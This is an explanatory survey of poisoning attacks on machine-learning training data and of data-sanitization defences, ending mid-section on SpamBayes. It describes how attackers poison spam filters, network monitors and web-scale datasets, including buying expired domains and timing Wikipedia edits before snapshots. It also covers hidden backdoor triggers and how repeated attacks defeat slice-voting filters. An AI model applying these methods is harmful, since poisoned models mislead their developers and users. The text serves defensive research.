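# Data sanitization against training-data attacks, and the "garbage in, garbage out" principle

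## How an attacker can influence what a model learns

Data sanitization is the practice of finding and removing malicious examples from a machine-learning model's training data. It is a defence against poisoning attacks, which older papers call "causative attacks". In a poisoning attack, someone with no access to the finished model, or to the computers that run it, changes what the model learns by slipping harmful examples into its training data. The maxim "garbage in, garbage out" makes cleaning the data an appealing defence, but how much it helps depends on how models learn from examples and who supplies them.

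### Training, with and without an attacker

Most research on poisoning concerns supervised learning, where each training example pairs an input with a label. For example, an email might be labelled "spam" or "legitimate", and a record of network activity "normal" or "intrusion". The model predicts a label for each input, and its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, usually written θ. A loss function ℓ(θ; x, y) measures how badly the model does on one example with input x and label y. The loss is never negative, and it grows as the prediction gets worse. Training is a search for the θ with the smallest average loss over all the examples.

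Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, put an attacker into this procedure by treating it as a game. The world supplies n clean examples, the set D_c. The attacker looks at them and adds a second set, D_p, of εn poison points. The defender then trains on everything:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{(1+\varepsilon)\,n}\Bigg[\underbrace{\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c}\ell(\theta;x,y)}_{\text{clean data: } n \text{ points}}+\underbrace{\sum_{(x,y)\in D_p}\ell(\theta;x,y)}_{\text{poison: } \varepsilon n \text{ points}}\Bigg]$$

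The contamination fraction ε is the number of poison points divided by the number of clean points. At ε = 0.03, the attacker has added three points for every hundred clean ones, so poison makes up slightly less than 3% of the final training set. The training loss weights poison and clean points equally because the training procedure has no information about which points came from the attacker.

Suppose a model is a single number, trained to minimize the average squared distance to its data points. The trained model is then the mean of the data. If an attacker adds three points at 100 to 100 clean points that average 0, the mean moves to about 2.9. If the three points are at 10,000 instead, it moves to about 291. The damage therefore depends on the values of the poison points as well as their number. Steinhardt and colleagues note that in some settings a single point can change the model arbitrarily.

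### How attackers reach the data

Computer security traditionally keeps strangers outside a boundary around the system, but training data come from outside that boundary by design. Steinhardt and colleagues point out that when a system learns from its users, an attacker can inject data "simply by creating a user account".

Spam filters are the oldest familiar case. They periodically retrain on new mail because spam changes, and anyone can send mail. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes a spammer who sends harmless-looking messages containing words from a planned campaign, so that the filter learns to treat those words as signs of legitimate mail. The scheme fails if the filter does not retrain before the campaign starts. Attackers can also manipulate user feedback. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an overview that draws on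 Gmail's defences, reports that spammers tried to shift Gmail's filter by marking masses of spam as "not spam", with at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. It does not claim that any of them worked. In the laboratory, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made a spam filter useless by controlling only 1% of its training messages.

Network monitors are vulnerable in much the same way. One type learns what normal traffic looks like from live traffic and raises an alarm when something departs from that pattern. It is retrained to keep up with legitimate changes in traffic, so it also adapts to traffic an attacker adds. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) describe how an attacker can exploit this before a denial-of-service attack (a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm its target). The attacker adds junk traffic along the chosen route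 during training, and the monitor comes to treat large swings on that route as normal. When the junk grew by 5% or 15% a week, the monitor missed a significantly higher share of attacks within a few weeks. Growth of 1% or 2% a week took many weeks to have the same effect but was harder to notice.

Models trained on text and images from the web use data from a great many people, nearly all of them strangers to the developer. It was long unclear how an attacker could be sure that a given poisoned page would end up in anyone's training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways. The first exploits image collections that are distributed as lists of web addresses with captions, so each user downloads the images afresh. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, and whoever buys such a domain decides what later users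 download from it. For $60, the team could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million. The second exploits Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots on a predictable schedule. Model developers train on these snapshots. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit made just before a snapshot stays in that snapshot even after they undo it on the site.

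Carlini and colleagues then simulated such an attack on a private copy of LAION-400M. By altering 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the collection, they made a model misclassify a particular image in 60% of attempts. They looked for real attacks of this kind in LAION-400M and one smaller collection and found no sign of any. To address the lapsed domains, they propose publishing a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint of a file) for every image, so that users can check that they downloaded the same file the compilers saw. This catches images changed after the collection was compiled, but catching images that were already poisoned requires some judgement about their content.

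NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, considers poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because it requires some control over training, but it lists real cases. In 2016, Microsoft had to withdraw its chatbot Tay within a day because users had taught it to misbehave. In another case, somebody fed variants of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, so that it would misclassify the family. Like Gmail's filter, these systems kept updating on new input after release. Most recorded attacks have therefore been on continuously retrained systems, though there is evidence that attacking a web-scale collection would be cheap.

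### The taxonomy of 2006

The field's vocabulary comes largely from *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006). Its running example is an intrusion detection system, a program that sorts network events into normal activity and intrusions. The paper classifies every attack on such a learner along three axes.

One way to classify attacks is by the attacker's influence. In a causative attack, the attacker changes the training process through the training data. In an exploratory attack, the attacker leaves training alone and looks for weaknesses in the finished model, for instance by trying inputs until one gets through. A spammer who misspells a suspicious word to get past an existing filter is making an exploratory attack, which cleaning the training data cannot rule out.

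Attacks also vary in specificity. Barreno and colleagues treat this as a spectrum, from targeted attacks, which concern one or a few inputs, to indiscriminate attacks, which concern a broad class of inputs.

The remaining axis is the kind of harm. An integrity attack makes the detector pass intrusions as normal, which is to say that it produces false negatives. An availability attack produces so many errors, false alarms included, that the system becomes unusable. The causative half of their table has four cells, and each has a natural illustration in intrusion detection:

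| Causative attack | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | The detector learns to ignore one particular exploit that the attacker means to use | The detector learns to block legitimate connections to one service, such as a single company's web server |
| Indiscriminate | The detector learns to ignore some exploit or other, and any one will do for the attacker | The detector blocks legitimate connections so widely that nobody can work with it |

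Besides causing disruption, an availability attack can make other attacks possible, because an administrator may switch off a detector that rejects too much honest traffic.

Later papers adjusted the scheme. Barreno and colleagues (2010) tied availability more closely to false positives, and Huang and colleagues added privacy as a third kind of harm. The more important change is in how the terms are now usually used. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a 2022 survey of the field by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, describes indiscriminate poisoning as an attack that raises a model's errors in general, and targeted poisoning as one that causes errors on chosen inputs. This usage combines two of the original axes, so the lower left cell of the table more or less disappears.

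NIST observes that an indiscriminate attack tends to be noticeable because it lowers the model's ordinary accuracy figures. A targeted attack may change the answer to one question without changing any of those figures. Testing only the finished model could therefore miss it, so defenders have more reason to examine the training data when guarding against targeted attacks than against indiscriminate ones.

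### Backdoors, clean labels and attackers who know the filter

A backdoor attack goes beyond ordinary targeted poisoning by teaching a model to misbehave only when the input contains a pattern the attacker chose, called the trigger. For example, if the training photos for a face-recognition system include several people wearing the same unusual sunglasses, all labeled as one employee, the system may identify anyone wearing those sunglasses as that employee. The attacker has to poison the training data and later show the trigger to the trained model, but the model behaves normally on other inputs, so testing it on clean data won't reveal the backdoor.

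In the sunglasses example, the labels are wrong, and a person who checked the photos would notice. Clean-label poison is harder to notice because its labels look correct to a human inspector. NIST gives the realistic example of malware detection, where an attacker can upload a program file to a threat-intelligence service but antivirus tools label it, so the attacker controls only the file's contents. With images, the attacker usually makes a change too slight for people to see, so a picture of a dog still looks like a dog and is still labeled "dog".

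Clean-label poison, whose labels look correct to a human reviewer, is chiefly a problem for defenders who already check their data carefully. The people who compile web-scale datasets cannot inspect billions of items by hand, and Carlini and colleagues note that attacks on such datasets do not need this kind of stealth.

An adaptive attacker knows the filter, the rule that decides which training points to remove, and chooses poison that passes it. If a mail provider discards any training message longer than 5,000 words, an adaptive attacker sends messages of 4,900 words. Steinhardt and colleagues, who let the attacker see even the clean data, concede that assuming this much knowledge may seem generous. They reply that security engineers have long considered it poor practice to rely on secrecy, and that a determined attacker can often work out how a system operates. Practitioners do sometimes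 rely on secrecy (the Gmail defences that Bursztein lists include "a few other secret techniques"), and a spammer in 2017 presumably knew much less about Gmail than the theory assumes. Still, the assumption seems right for judging a published filter. The possible attacks are nearly limitless, so success against last year's attacks is weak evidence that a filter will stop an attacker who has read how it works.

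### The defender's two errors

A filter can mistakenly keep poisoned data or discard clean data. These errors concern training points and are separate from the finished model's false negatives and false positives, though they contribute to them. A stricter filter keeps less poisoned data but discards more clean data.

An attacker who controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M would control about 41,000 images. A filter that caught 97% of them would still let about 1,200 through. That is more than the 1,000 that sufficed in the simulated attack, though all the images in that test served one purpose and had captions that the researchers had picked for it. If the same filter wrongly discarded 1% of clean images, it would remove about four million of them, roughly a hundred for every poisoned image it caught.

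Losing four million images would matter little if they were a random 1% of the collection. But filters do not discard at random, and Carlini and colleagues cite a warning from an earlier audit of LAION-400M that careless filtering tends to erase the experiences of marginalized groups. In intrusion detection, the clean points most at risk might well be records of rare but genuine events, which are also the hardest to replace. Similarly, the mathematical guarantees of Steinhardt and colleagues hold only if the filter is not so strict that it removes important clean points.

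Few of these problems had a tested answer in 2006. Barreno and colleagues called their own section on defences speculative and left it to future research to determine whether the techniques worked. Against causative attacks, their summary table lists only regularization, which penalizes complicated models so that the training data have less influence on the result, and, for targeted attacks, some randomness in where the model draws the line between classes. They raised the idea of dropping data outside the table, in a remark on detecting attacks. As the adversary's control over the data increases, they wrote, the learner's best strategy is "to ignore potentially tainted data". They also suggested testing the trained detector on a special set of known intrusions, since an unusual number of misses could mean that someone had tampered with the training. Such a test might show that the data had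 been poisoned, but not which points to remove.

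## "Garbage in, garbage out": where the phrase came from and what it argues

When Barreno and colleagues advised learners to ignore tainted data, they were restating a saying that programmers had used for about fifty years. "Garbage in, garbage out" (GIGO) now usually means that poor data produce poor results, but the people who first used the phrase meant several different things by it, and some of those meanings support data sanitization better than others.

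### From wrong figures to bad data

The idea is older than the phrase. Charles Babbage, who began designing mechanical calculating machines in the early 1820s, recalled in his 1864 memoir that two members of Parliament had separately asked him, "if you put into the machine wrong figures, will the right answers come out?" He wrote that he could not grasp the confusion behind the question. Atlas Obscura's *Is This the First Time Anyone Printed, ‘Garbage In, Garbage Out’?* traces the idea to these exchanges. Babbage did offer a partial answer, which was that he could build his later machine, the Analytical Engine, so that if somebody stopped it and turned its number wheels to the wrong digits, it would still do the next calculation correctly. He considered this useless, since the machine ought to be kept behind glass under lock and key anyway.

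The earliest reported use of the phrase in print is in the *Hammond Times*, an Indiana newspaper, of 10 November 1957. Word Histories' *garbage in, garbage out* reprints the passage, which is about the US Army's new computer programmers. One of them, William Mellin, mentioned the phrase while explaining how programmers check their work: "If the problem has been sloppily programmed the answer will be just as incorrect." He added that the machine could not correct a programmer's mistakes because it could not think for itself. Mellin applied the phrase to bad programs, which could give wrong answers even from correct data.

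Over the next few years the meaning drifted towards data. *Antedatings in the Yale Book of Quotations* (Shapiro, 2006) cites a business journal quoting an unnamed consultant's use of the phrase in 1959. *GIGO (1961)* (Zimmer, 2005) cites a vice-admiral, John Hayward, who told the *Los Angeles Times* in July 1961 that a computer system was only as good as the men who operated it. That October a Virginia newspaper tied the phrase to the quality of the information that operators fed into a Navy supply computer, and a year later the president of an aviation company's electronics division lectured managers on the "Law of GIGO". In April 1963 a syndicated report on the US tax authority's new computer centre called the phrase "an adage of computer men", according to World Wide Words' *Garbage in, garbage out*. For a long time people thought that report was the phrase's first appearance in print.

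Nobody knows who coined the phrase. At least five books credit George Fuechsel, who taught IBM's customers to use the 305 RAMAC computer, but Atlas Obscura found that Fuechsel himself was unsure. In a 2004 blog comment, he wrote that he had come up with the phrase in 1958 or 1959 and had always believed he coined it, then asked, "Did I?" In 2007 an anonymous editor added the claim to Wikipedia without the doubt, and somebody marked it as needing a citation. A book repeated the claim three years later, and in 2011 an editor cited that book as the source. Fuechsel may well have thought of the phrase independently, but Mellin used it first. The episode is a small example of bad data passing an inspection, because the editors checked only that a source existed.

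Most of these speakers had accidental errors in mind. The free-market writer Leonard Read was an exception. In March 1964 he compared a market to a computer and its prices to the computer's output. He argued that Soviet prices were useless as signals because the people in charge had rigged the data. In Read's version somebody supplies the garbage on purpose, as in a poisoning attack.

An early critic of the phrase, W. E. Patton, complained in a letter to the *Los Angeles Times* of 11 December 1961 that data-processing staff had coined "Gigo" to defend themselves when their systems performed badly. He argued that a proper system covered input, processing and output, and should "provide controls for securing the proper results in each case". On this view, an engineer who expects garbage has a duty to do something about it. Sanitization is one such control on input. For a learning system, controls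 on processing would mean training methods that limit how much a few bad examples can change the model.

A later joke changed the ending to "garbage in, gospel out". Michael Hart used it in a September 1990 mailing-list post, collected in *4.0496 Words* (Shannon, Blundell and Hart, 1990), and wondered whether he had invented it. He explained that everybody knows people make mistakes when they enter data, but everybody assumes a computer's output is correct. The *GIGO* entry in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, lists both versions and treats the second as a criticism of excessive trust in computerized data. The joke fits poisoning rather well, because a model with a backdoor answers ordinary questions well, which leads people to trust it when they shouldn't.

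### The argument for sanitization

In a conventional program, Mellin's kind of garbage and the Navy's kind were separate problems. A wrong figure spoiled the answers calculated from it, while a mistake in the program could spoil every answer. Machine learning blurs the distinction because the training data determine the model's parameters, which take the place of a programmer's instructions. A bad training example is therefore more like a programming mistake than a wrong figure. It can affect every prediction the model makes, even those based on good inputs.

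This seems to make the maxim more relevant to machine learning than it was to the computers of 1957, and it suggests an argument for sanitization, which can be called the GIGO argument:

1. A model is only as good as its data.
2. An attacker's data are garbage.
3. A filter can tell garbage from good data.
4. Removing the garbage restores the model.

If all four premises hold, sanitization defeats poisoning. The maxim applies only to the first. It describes what happens when the input is bad, and it doesn't imply that good input guarantees good output, as Mellin's sloppy program shows. Premise 4 depends on something close to that guarantee, so it needs separate support.

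### Random errors and aimed errors

Premise 1 is too strong, because learners can do very well on data full of mistakes as long as the mistakes are unrelated to one another.

Suppose a dataset contains 100 distinct inputs, with 100 labelled examples of each, and that there are two possible labels. The model simply predicts whichever label is more common for a given input. A careless worker labels the data and gets each label wrong with probability η = 0.3, independently of the others. The model makes a mistake on an input only if at least half of its n = 100 labels are wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value, limits the probability of this to

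$$\exp\!\big(-2n(\tfrac12-\eta)^2\big)=e^{-8}\approx 0.0003 .$$

Although the dataset contains around 3,000 wrong labels, the chance that the model makes any mistake across all 100 inputs is at most about 3%. More examples of each input would reduce that chance further.

Now suppose that the worker labels everything correctly, but an attacker adds poison at a contamination fraction of ε = 0.03, which is 300 points. The attacker puts 101 wrongly labelled examples on one input and 101 on another. The wrong labels outnumber the right ones on both inputs, so the model is certain to get both wrong. This takes a tenth as many wrong labels as the careless worker produced, and the attacker chooses which predictions to break. Collecting more data doesn't help if the attacker's share stays the same. With 1,000 clean examples of each input, the attacker has 3,000 poison points and can still flip two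 inputs.

The one-number model from earlier, the mean of its data, behaves the same way. Independent errors of typical size σ shift it by about σ/√n, which goes to zero as the number of points n grows. Poison placed at a distance b on one side shifts it by εb/(1+ε), no matter how large n is.

The important difference is whether the errors point in the same direction, because errors that do will not cancel out. This can happen without malice, as when a team of labellers shares one misconception and calls every husky a wolf. But honest errors are often at least partly independent, whereas an attacker has every reason to make the poison points work together. Evidence that a learner tolerates noise is therefore weak evidence that it tolerates poison.

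### When poor data help

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 go further and argue that data most people would call garbage can improve a model.

Large language models begin with a long stage of training called pretraining, in which they learn to predict text that comes mostly from the web. Developers usually filter this text heavily. One well-known filtered collection, DCLM-Baseline, keeps about 1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether filtering still helps when a developer has plenty of computing power. They made five filtered versions of a random sample of Common Crawl containing about 670 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The loosest filter kept about half of the text and the strictest kept 2.1%. They trained models of different sizes on each version, for increasing lengths of time,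 to find the best result each dataset could produce. They measured how well the models predicted text from three other collections.

With the smallest model, the unfiltered text showed no sign of catching up with four of the five filtered versions. But once the models had about 330 million parameters and had trained for long enough, the unfiltered text beat all five. Mohri and colleagues then deliberately added junk, either random strings of made-up words from a list of 10,000 or real web pages with the words scrambled. Both kinds made small models worse. Larger models did nearly as well with the random strings as without them, and the 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with the scrambled pages than without them, even when there was more scrambled text than untouched text. The likely reason is that a scrambled sentence about Paris still shows that "Paris" and "France" tend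 to occur together.

Why should size matter so much? Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can handle junk and good text in separate parts of itself, while a small one has to make them share. They prove a version of this for a much simpler model, which is linear and has a limited capacity called its rank, r. The model has to learn several tasks whose inputs are completely distinguishable. Its lowest possible error is

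$$\sum_{j=r+1}^{\rho}\sigma_j^2\;+\;\text{(unavoidable noise)},$$

where σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_ρ are the strengths of the ρ separate patterns in the combined tasks. Each unit of rank captures one pattern, strongest first, and whatever the model has no room for adds to the error. Once r reaches ρ, the sum is empty, and a junk task costs the model nothing on the others.

This is good news about junk, but it seems to me less comforting about poison.

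A backdoor is also a separate rule for distinguishable inputs, those that contain the trigger. By the same reasoning, a model with spare capacity could learn the backdoor without getting worse at its ordinary work, which is what the attacker wants. Mohri and colleagues measured average performance on ordinary text, which would not reveal the backdoor.

Mohri and colleagues think some bad data are harmful. They expect that a model that reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough will learn the wrong capital. But they argue that such falsehoods are rare in Common Crawl. To check this, they had a language model classify web pages related to exam questions in four subjects. Pages supporting the correct answer outnumbered pages contradicting it by more than ten to one. However, that ratio describes what the web contained before 2023, and an attacker would try to change it for a particular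 fact.

They estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection would beat training on a standard filtered version only once training uses around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest pretraining runs so far. Below that level, they expect filtering to remain important.

A second challenge to the maxim concerns tabular data, such as hospital records. In *From Garbage to Gold*, Lee-St. John, Lawson and Piechowski-Jozwiak (2026) set out to explain why a model at a hospital in Abu Dhabi had predicted first strokes and heart attacks better than they would have expected from the standard risk score. The model used several thousand error-prone variables from the records of 588,105 patients, and nobody had cleaned the data by hand.

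Their explanation separates two kinds of noise. Suppose a patient's risk of stroke depends on the health of their arteries, which nobody observes directly. A blood pressure reading may be wrong, and cleaning the data can fix that. But even a perfect reading reveals only part of the arteries' condition, and cleaning cannot reveal the rest. Thousands of inaccurate records that each reflect the hidden condition in a different way can reveal more than a few perfect ones. Lee-St. John and colleagues prove this for yes-or-no variables whose recording errors are independent of one another.

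The hospital result supports the theory only modestly, because the comparison with the standard risk score changed both the number of variables and the cleanliness of the data. Lee-St. John and colleagues also say that they would prefer many clean variables to many dirty ones, and that cleaning the labels (the outcomes a model learns to predict) remains valuable. Systematic errors also limit the benefit of using many dirty variables. The theory's case for dirty data therefore does not cover attackers who can alter the labels or many of the variables together.

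The kind of error also matters for image generators. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) studied models that learn both what good images look like and which label goes with which image, and found that wrong labels did not affect the first ability. A mislabelled picture can still teach a model about images, even when it teaches the wrong label.

The most direct challenge to the maxim is probably by Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained versions of a language model with about a billion parameters on cleaned web text plus increasing amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. They kept the amount of clean text constant so that any difference came from the additions. The untreated model became more toxic as the share of 4chan text rose, up to 20% of the total. On one test, its toxicity score rose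 from 41.4 with clean data to 49.5 with 10% toxic data, on a scale of 0 to 100.

They then applied steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a chosen concept as it writes. Weak steering lowered the clean model's score to 36.3 and the other model's to 16.3, with almost the same small loss of general ability. Li and colleagues think that a model trained on plenty of toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, which makes it easier to suppress without disturbing anything else. The benefit was greatest at 10% toxic text and shrank beyond that, and they warn that the best proportion for other models would have to be found by experiment.

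Earlier evidence is similar, though less dramatic. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering toxic text out of the training data made a model worse at recognizing toxicity but also less likely to produce it. In one case, a filter that removed about 9% of a large text collection lowered the model's overall score for recognizing toxicity by only 1.0 and its score for producing it by 18.1. A developer who planned to release that model without further treatment might reasonably choose the filter.

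Steering worked for Li and colleagues because they knew what they wanted to remove. They could show the model toxic and harmless text and find how its internal activity differed between the two. A developer whose data contain a hidden backdoor does not know the trigger or the behaviour it produces, and so has no obvious concept to steer away from.

### Is an attacker's data garbage?

Premise 2 fails in one of the oldest experiments in the field. When Nelson, Barreno and colleagues disabled a spam filter, their attack messages were spam and were correctly labeled. But the messages also contained many words that people use in ordinary mail, so the filter came to associate those words with spam. An inspector checking each message and its label would have found nothing to correct. The junk traffic that Huang and colleagues described raises a similar problem, because the network monitor measured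 it accurately.

So accurate data can harm a model, and the 4chan posts suggest that unpleasant data can be useful. Clean-label poison is a more deliberate case of accurate but harmful data, since the attacker designs it to pass inspection. In all of these cases, how good an example looks is a poor guide to its effect on the model.

A defender of the GIGO argument could define "garbage" as whatever harms the model. That would make premise 2 true by definition, but premise 3 much harder to satisfy. A filter would have to work out how each example affects the finished model, which can depend on the other examples, rather than look for flaws visible in the examples themselves, such as misspellings, wrong labels or nonsense. One spam message full of ordinary words does little damage to a spam filter trained on it, while a thousand might ruin the spam filter. Mohri and colleagues note that harmful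 text could be false yet look identical to high-quality text, and a filter that scores documents by quality would presumably keep it.

Whether premises 3 and 4 hold depends on the filter. Premise 3 could hold against careless attackers but fail once an adaptive attacker has studied the filter. Premise 4 fails if the filter keeps enough poison, or discards enough clean data, to matter.

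## What data sanitization is, and its first two forms

Specific filters are easier to evaluate than filters in general, both on whether they can detect poisoned data and on whether removing it restores the model. Researchers in computer security built two early filters between 2007 and 2010. One trains many small models on separate stretches of data and combines their votes on each training example. The other trains a model with and without an example and checks whether the example made the model worse.

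### A filter followed by ordinary training

Sanitization has two stages. A filter goes through the training data and gives each point a value φ of 1 (keep) or 0 (discard), and then the usual training procedure runs on the points that remain:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c\cup D_p}\varphi(x,y)\;\ell(\theta;x,y),\qquad \varphi(x,y)\in\{0,1\}$$

This is the earlier training problem with φ added. It also omits the averaging constant, which doesn't affect which θ is best. A perfect filter would set φ to 0 for every poison point and 1 for every clean one, so the defender would get the same model that the clean data alone would have produced.

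An engineer can put a filter in front of an existing system without changing its learning algorithm. But the filter can only keep or remove each data point, whereas robust learning can keep a doubtful point and limit its effect.

Several other practices also go by the name of data cleaning, and it helps to keep them apart from sanitization.

Label correction keeps a training input but changes its label. *Label sanitization against label flipping poisoning attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2019) proposes finding points with suspicious labels and relabelling them, as a defence against attackers who control some of the training labels. If a malicious annotator labels a photograph of a wolf as a dog, a filter would discard the photograph, while relabelling would keep it and change the label to "wolf". This saves data, but a mistake can do more harm. When a correctly labelled wolf is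 wrongly suspected, filtering loses one photograph, whereas relabelling adds a wrong label to the dataset. Relabelling also doesn't help when the labels are already right, as they were in the spam messages full of ordinary words.

Like filtering, removing duplicates discards data, but because it is redundant rather than because it is suspected to be harmful. If 500 websites carry the same news agency story, a developer might keep one copy. This can hinder an attacker who repeats one example many times. In the earlier example of an input with 100 correct labels and 101 wrong ones, removing duplicates would leave a tie, with one of each. But it also removes the influence that the correct labels had through repetition, and an attacker can evade it by making every copy slightly different.

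Provenance rules accept data according to where they came from. For example, a factory might train a model only on readings from sensors inside a locked building, without examining the readings. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes the kind of record such a rule relies on, which lists the device that produced a data point, its firmware version, the user's account and the time, and is cryptographically protected against forgery. A provenance rule fails if an attacker takes over a trusted source, and it is hard to apply to text from millions of strangers. Provenance can still help a filter, as Baracaldo and colleagues went on to show.

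### Voting among models of short time slices

A network monitor that trains on live traffic also learns from the attacks in it and later treats them as normal. Nobody can check millions of packets (the small units of data that networks carry) by hand. *Data Sanitization* (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, 2007) proposed a way to clean such traffic automatically, and the group's fuller account, *Casting out Demons* (2008), tested it on three servers.

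The group recorded about 500 hours of traffic, which came to roughly four million packets. The method then works as follows:

1. Cut the first 300 hours into 100 slices of three hours each.
2. Train a small detector, which the group calls a micro-model, on each slice.
3. Run every packet from the next 100 hours past all 100 micro-models. Each one labels the packet normal (0) or abnormal (1).
4. Combine the labels into a score, and discard every packet whose score is above a threshold V.
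5. Train the final detector on the packets that remain.

The last 100 hours were for testing. The score of packet P_j is a weighted average of its labels:

$$\text{SCORE}(P_j)=\frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,L_{j,i},\qquad W=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i$$

Here L_{j,i} is the label that micro-model i gives the packet, N is the number of micro-models, and w_i is the weight of micro-model i. The weights are either equal or proportional to the number of packets in each slice. Proportional weights worked slightly better.

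Suppose a worm, a program that spreads itself from machine to machine, hits the server one afternoon and appears in two of the 100 slices. The micro-models trained on those two slices classify the worm as normal, but the other 98 were trained without it. If the worm appears again in the hours of traffic that the group is cleaning, its packets score about 0.98, and the filter discards them.

The method therefore depends on how many slices the attack has reached. Let N_p be the largest share of micro-models that any single attack could have poisoned. Those micro-models will label the attack normal, so with equal weights its score is at most 1 − N_p. The filter discards the attack only if that score exceeds V, which gives the condition

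$$1-V>N_p .$$

With V = 0.45, the filter can catch an attack present in up to 55% of the slices, provided that every other micro-model flags it. With V = 0.15, the limit is 85%. But a low threshold also discards legitimate traffic that most micro-models haven't seen, such as a backup that runs once a week. In the 2007 paper, Cretu and colleagues expected false alarms to rise because the cleaned data would lack rare but legitimate events. They did not consider all of the missing data a loss, since some rare data, such as the random strings in web cookies, carry no information about what normal traffic looks like.

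The length of the slices involves a similar compromise. A very short slice has too little traffic to train its micro-model. Long slices leave fewer micro-models to vote, so one attack can spoil a larger share of them. Slices of three to five hours worked well, and three hours gave the best results overall.

Cretu and colleagues tested the method with two existing detectors, Anagram and Payl, which both examine short sequences of bytes inside packets. The test traffic contained real attacks on web forum software. Without sanitization, the same attacks remained in the training data.

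| Detector and server | Attacks detected, without → with sanitization | False-positive rate, without → with sanitization |
|---|---|---|
| Anagram, www1 | 0% → 100% | 0.07% → 0.10% |
| Anagram, www | 0% → 100% | 0.01% → 0.34% |
| Anagram, lists | 0% → 100% | 0.04% → 0.10% |
| Payl, www1 | 0% → 76.8% | 0.84% → 6.64% |
| Payl, www | 40% → 61% | 6.02% → 10.43% |
| Payl, lists | 64.2% → 86.5% | 64.14% → 2.40% |

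With voting, Anagram went from missing every attack to catching every one. When it was given a list of known attack signatures instead, it caught only 17% to 20% of the attacks. Payl improved less because some attacks resembled the server's ordinary traffic in the features Payl measures, and cleaning the training data doesn't change which features it measures.

Attacks are so rare that even a small false-positive rate produces many more false alarms than there are attacks. The test traffic for the server www1 held 99 attack packets among about 775,000. A rate of 0.10% means around 775 false alarms, and Payl's 6.64% means more than 50,000. Cretu and colleagues proposed sending each suspicious packet to a slower, closely monitored copy of the server, which would run the packet and check whether it did any damage, so that a person wouldn't have to read every alarm.

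The results probably overstate the method's performance somewhat, because the group reported them for the thresholds that gave the best detection, all between 0.15 and 0.45, and finding those thresholds required knowing which packets were attacks. The group also acknowledges that nobody can fully determine which packets in a large sample of real traffic are attacks, so the detection rates cover only the attacks it had identified. *Towards Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection Sensors* (Ciocarlie, 2010), a doctoral thesis by the same lead researcher under a later surname, addresses the first problem. It describes a method that chooses the slice length and the threshold automatically from unlabelled traffic. On two sources of traffic, this method performed about as well as the hand-picked settings.

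### Attacks that last

This method depends on the assumption that attacks are brief. Cretu and colleagues argue that a worm outbreak is usually concentrated in a short period because administrators soon patch or disconnect the infected machines. They acknowledge that the assumption can fail while a fast worm is spreading or during a denial-of-service attack.

Slice voting fails more simply if an attacker knows how it works. In what the group calls a long-lasting training attack, the attacker keeps sending the same attack to the same site until every micro-model learns it. N_p is then 1, the attack's score is about 0, and the filter keeps it. The group tested this by putting a known attack packet into every slice and into the traffic to be cleaned. With V = 0.35, Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%, depending on the server. The false-positive rate stayed the same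 or fell slightly, so an administrator monitoring false alarms would not have noticed a problem. Slice voting would presumably also miss the slowly growing junk traffic that Huang and colleagues described, because that traffic is present week after week too.

Surprisingly, an attacker who varies the attack does worse than one who repeats it. Cretu and colleagues used a program that rewrites malicious code into a different form each time, a standard way to get past lists of known attacks. They put 20 variants into each of the 100 slices and another 100 variants into the traffic to be cleaned. Every micro-model flagged all 100, even though every slice contained malicious code of the same family. Micro-models detect what is new to them, and each variant was new, so an attacker has to repeat something recognizable to beat the vote.

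For persistent attacks, the group proposed that sites exchange models of abnormal traffic, which each site can train on the packets it has already discarded. Each site then removes from its own training data whatever its partners' models flag as abnormal. Exchanging models of normal traffic would make less sense, because normal traffic differs from site to site, while an attack looks much the same everywhere. To evade this defense, an attacker has to run the same long attack against every partner at the same time.

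In the test, only one of the three servers had a poisoned model. The detection rate on that server averaged between 45% and 52% before the exchange and reached 100% after it. There were two ways to apply the partners' models. Subtracting the shared features directly from the local model took under half a minute but raised the false-positive rate, to 0.71% on one server. Testing each training packet against the partners' models took between 11 and 33 minutes and left the false-positive rate at or below its earlier level.

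The remedy depends on at least one partner having caught the attack, and on the partners being honest. A page that is ordinary on one site may look abnormal to another, so a careless exchange can delete legitimate data. Cretu and colleagues note that a hostile partner could exploit this, and they leave the defence to future work. The approach is slightly circular, since a system for removing untrustworthy data depends on models that outsiders supply.

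### Attacks on a spam filter

The other early form of sanitization came from research on SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads at the time. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) attacked the filter in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* and then looked for a defence.

SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 (a sign of legitimate mail) and 1 (a sign of spam). Leaving aside a small adjustment for rare words, the score is

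$$P_S(w)=\frac{p_S(w)}{p_S(w)+p_H(w)},$$

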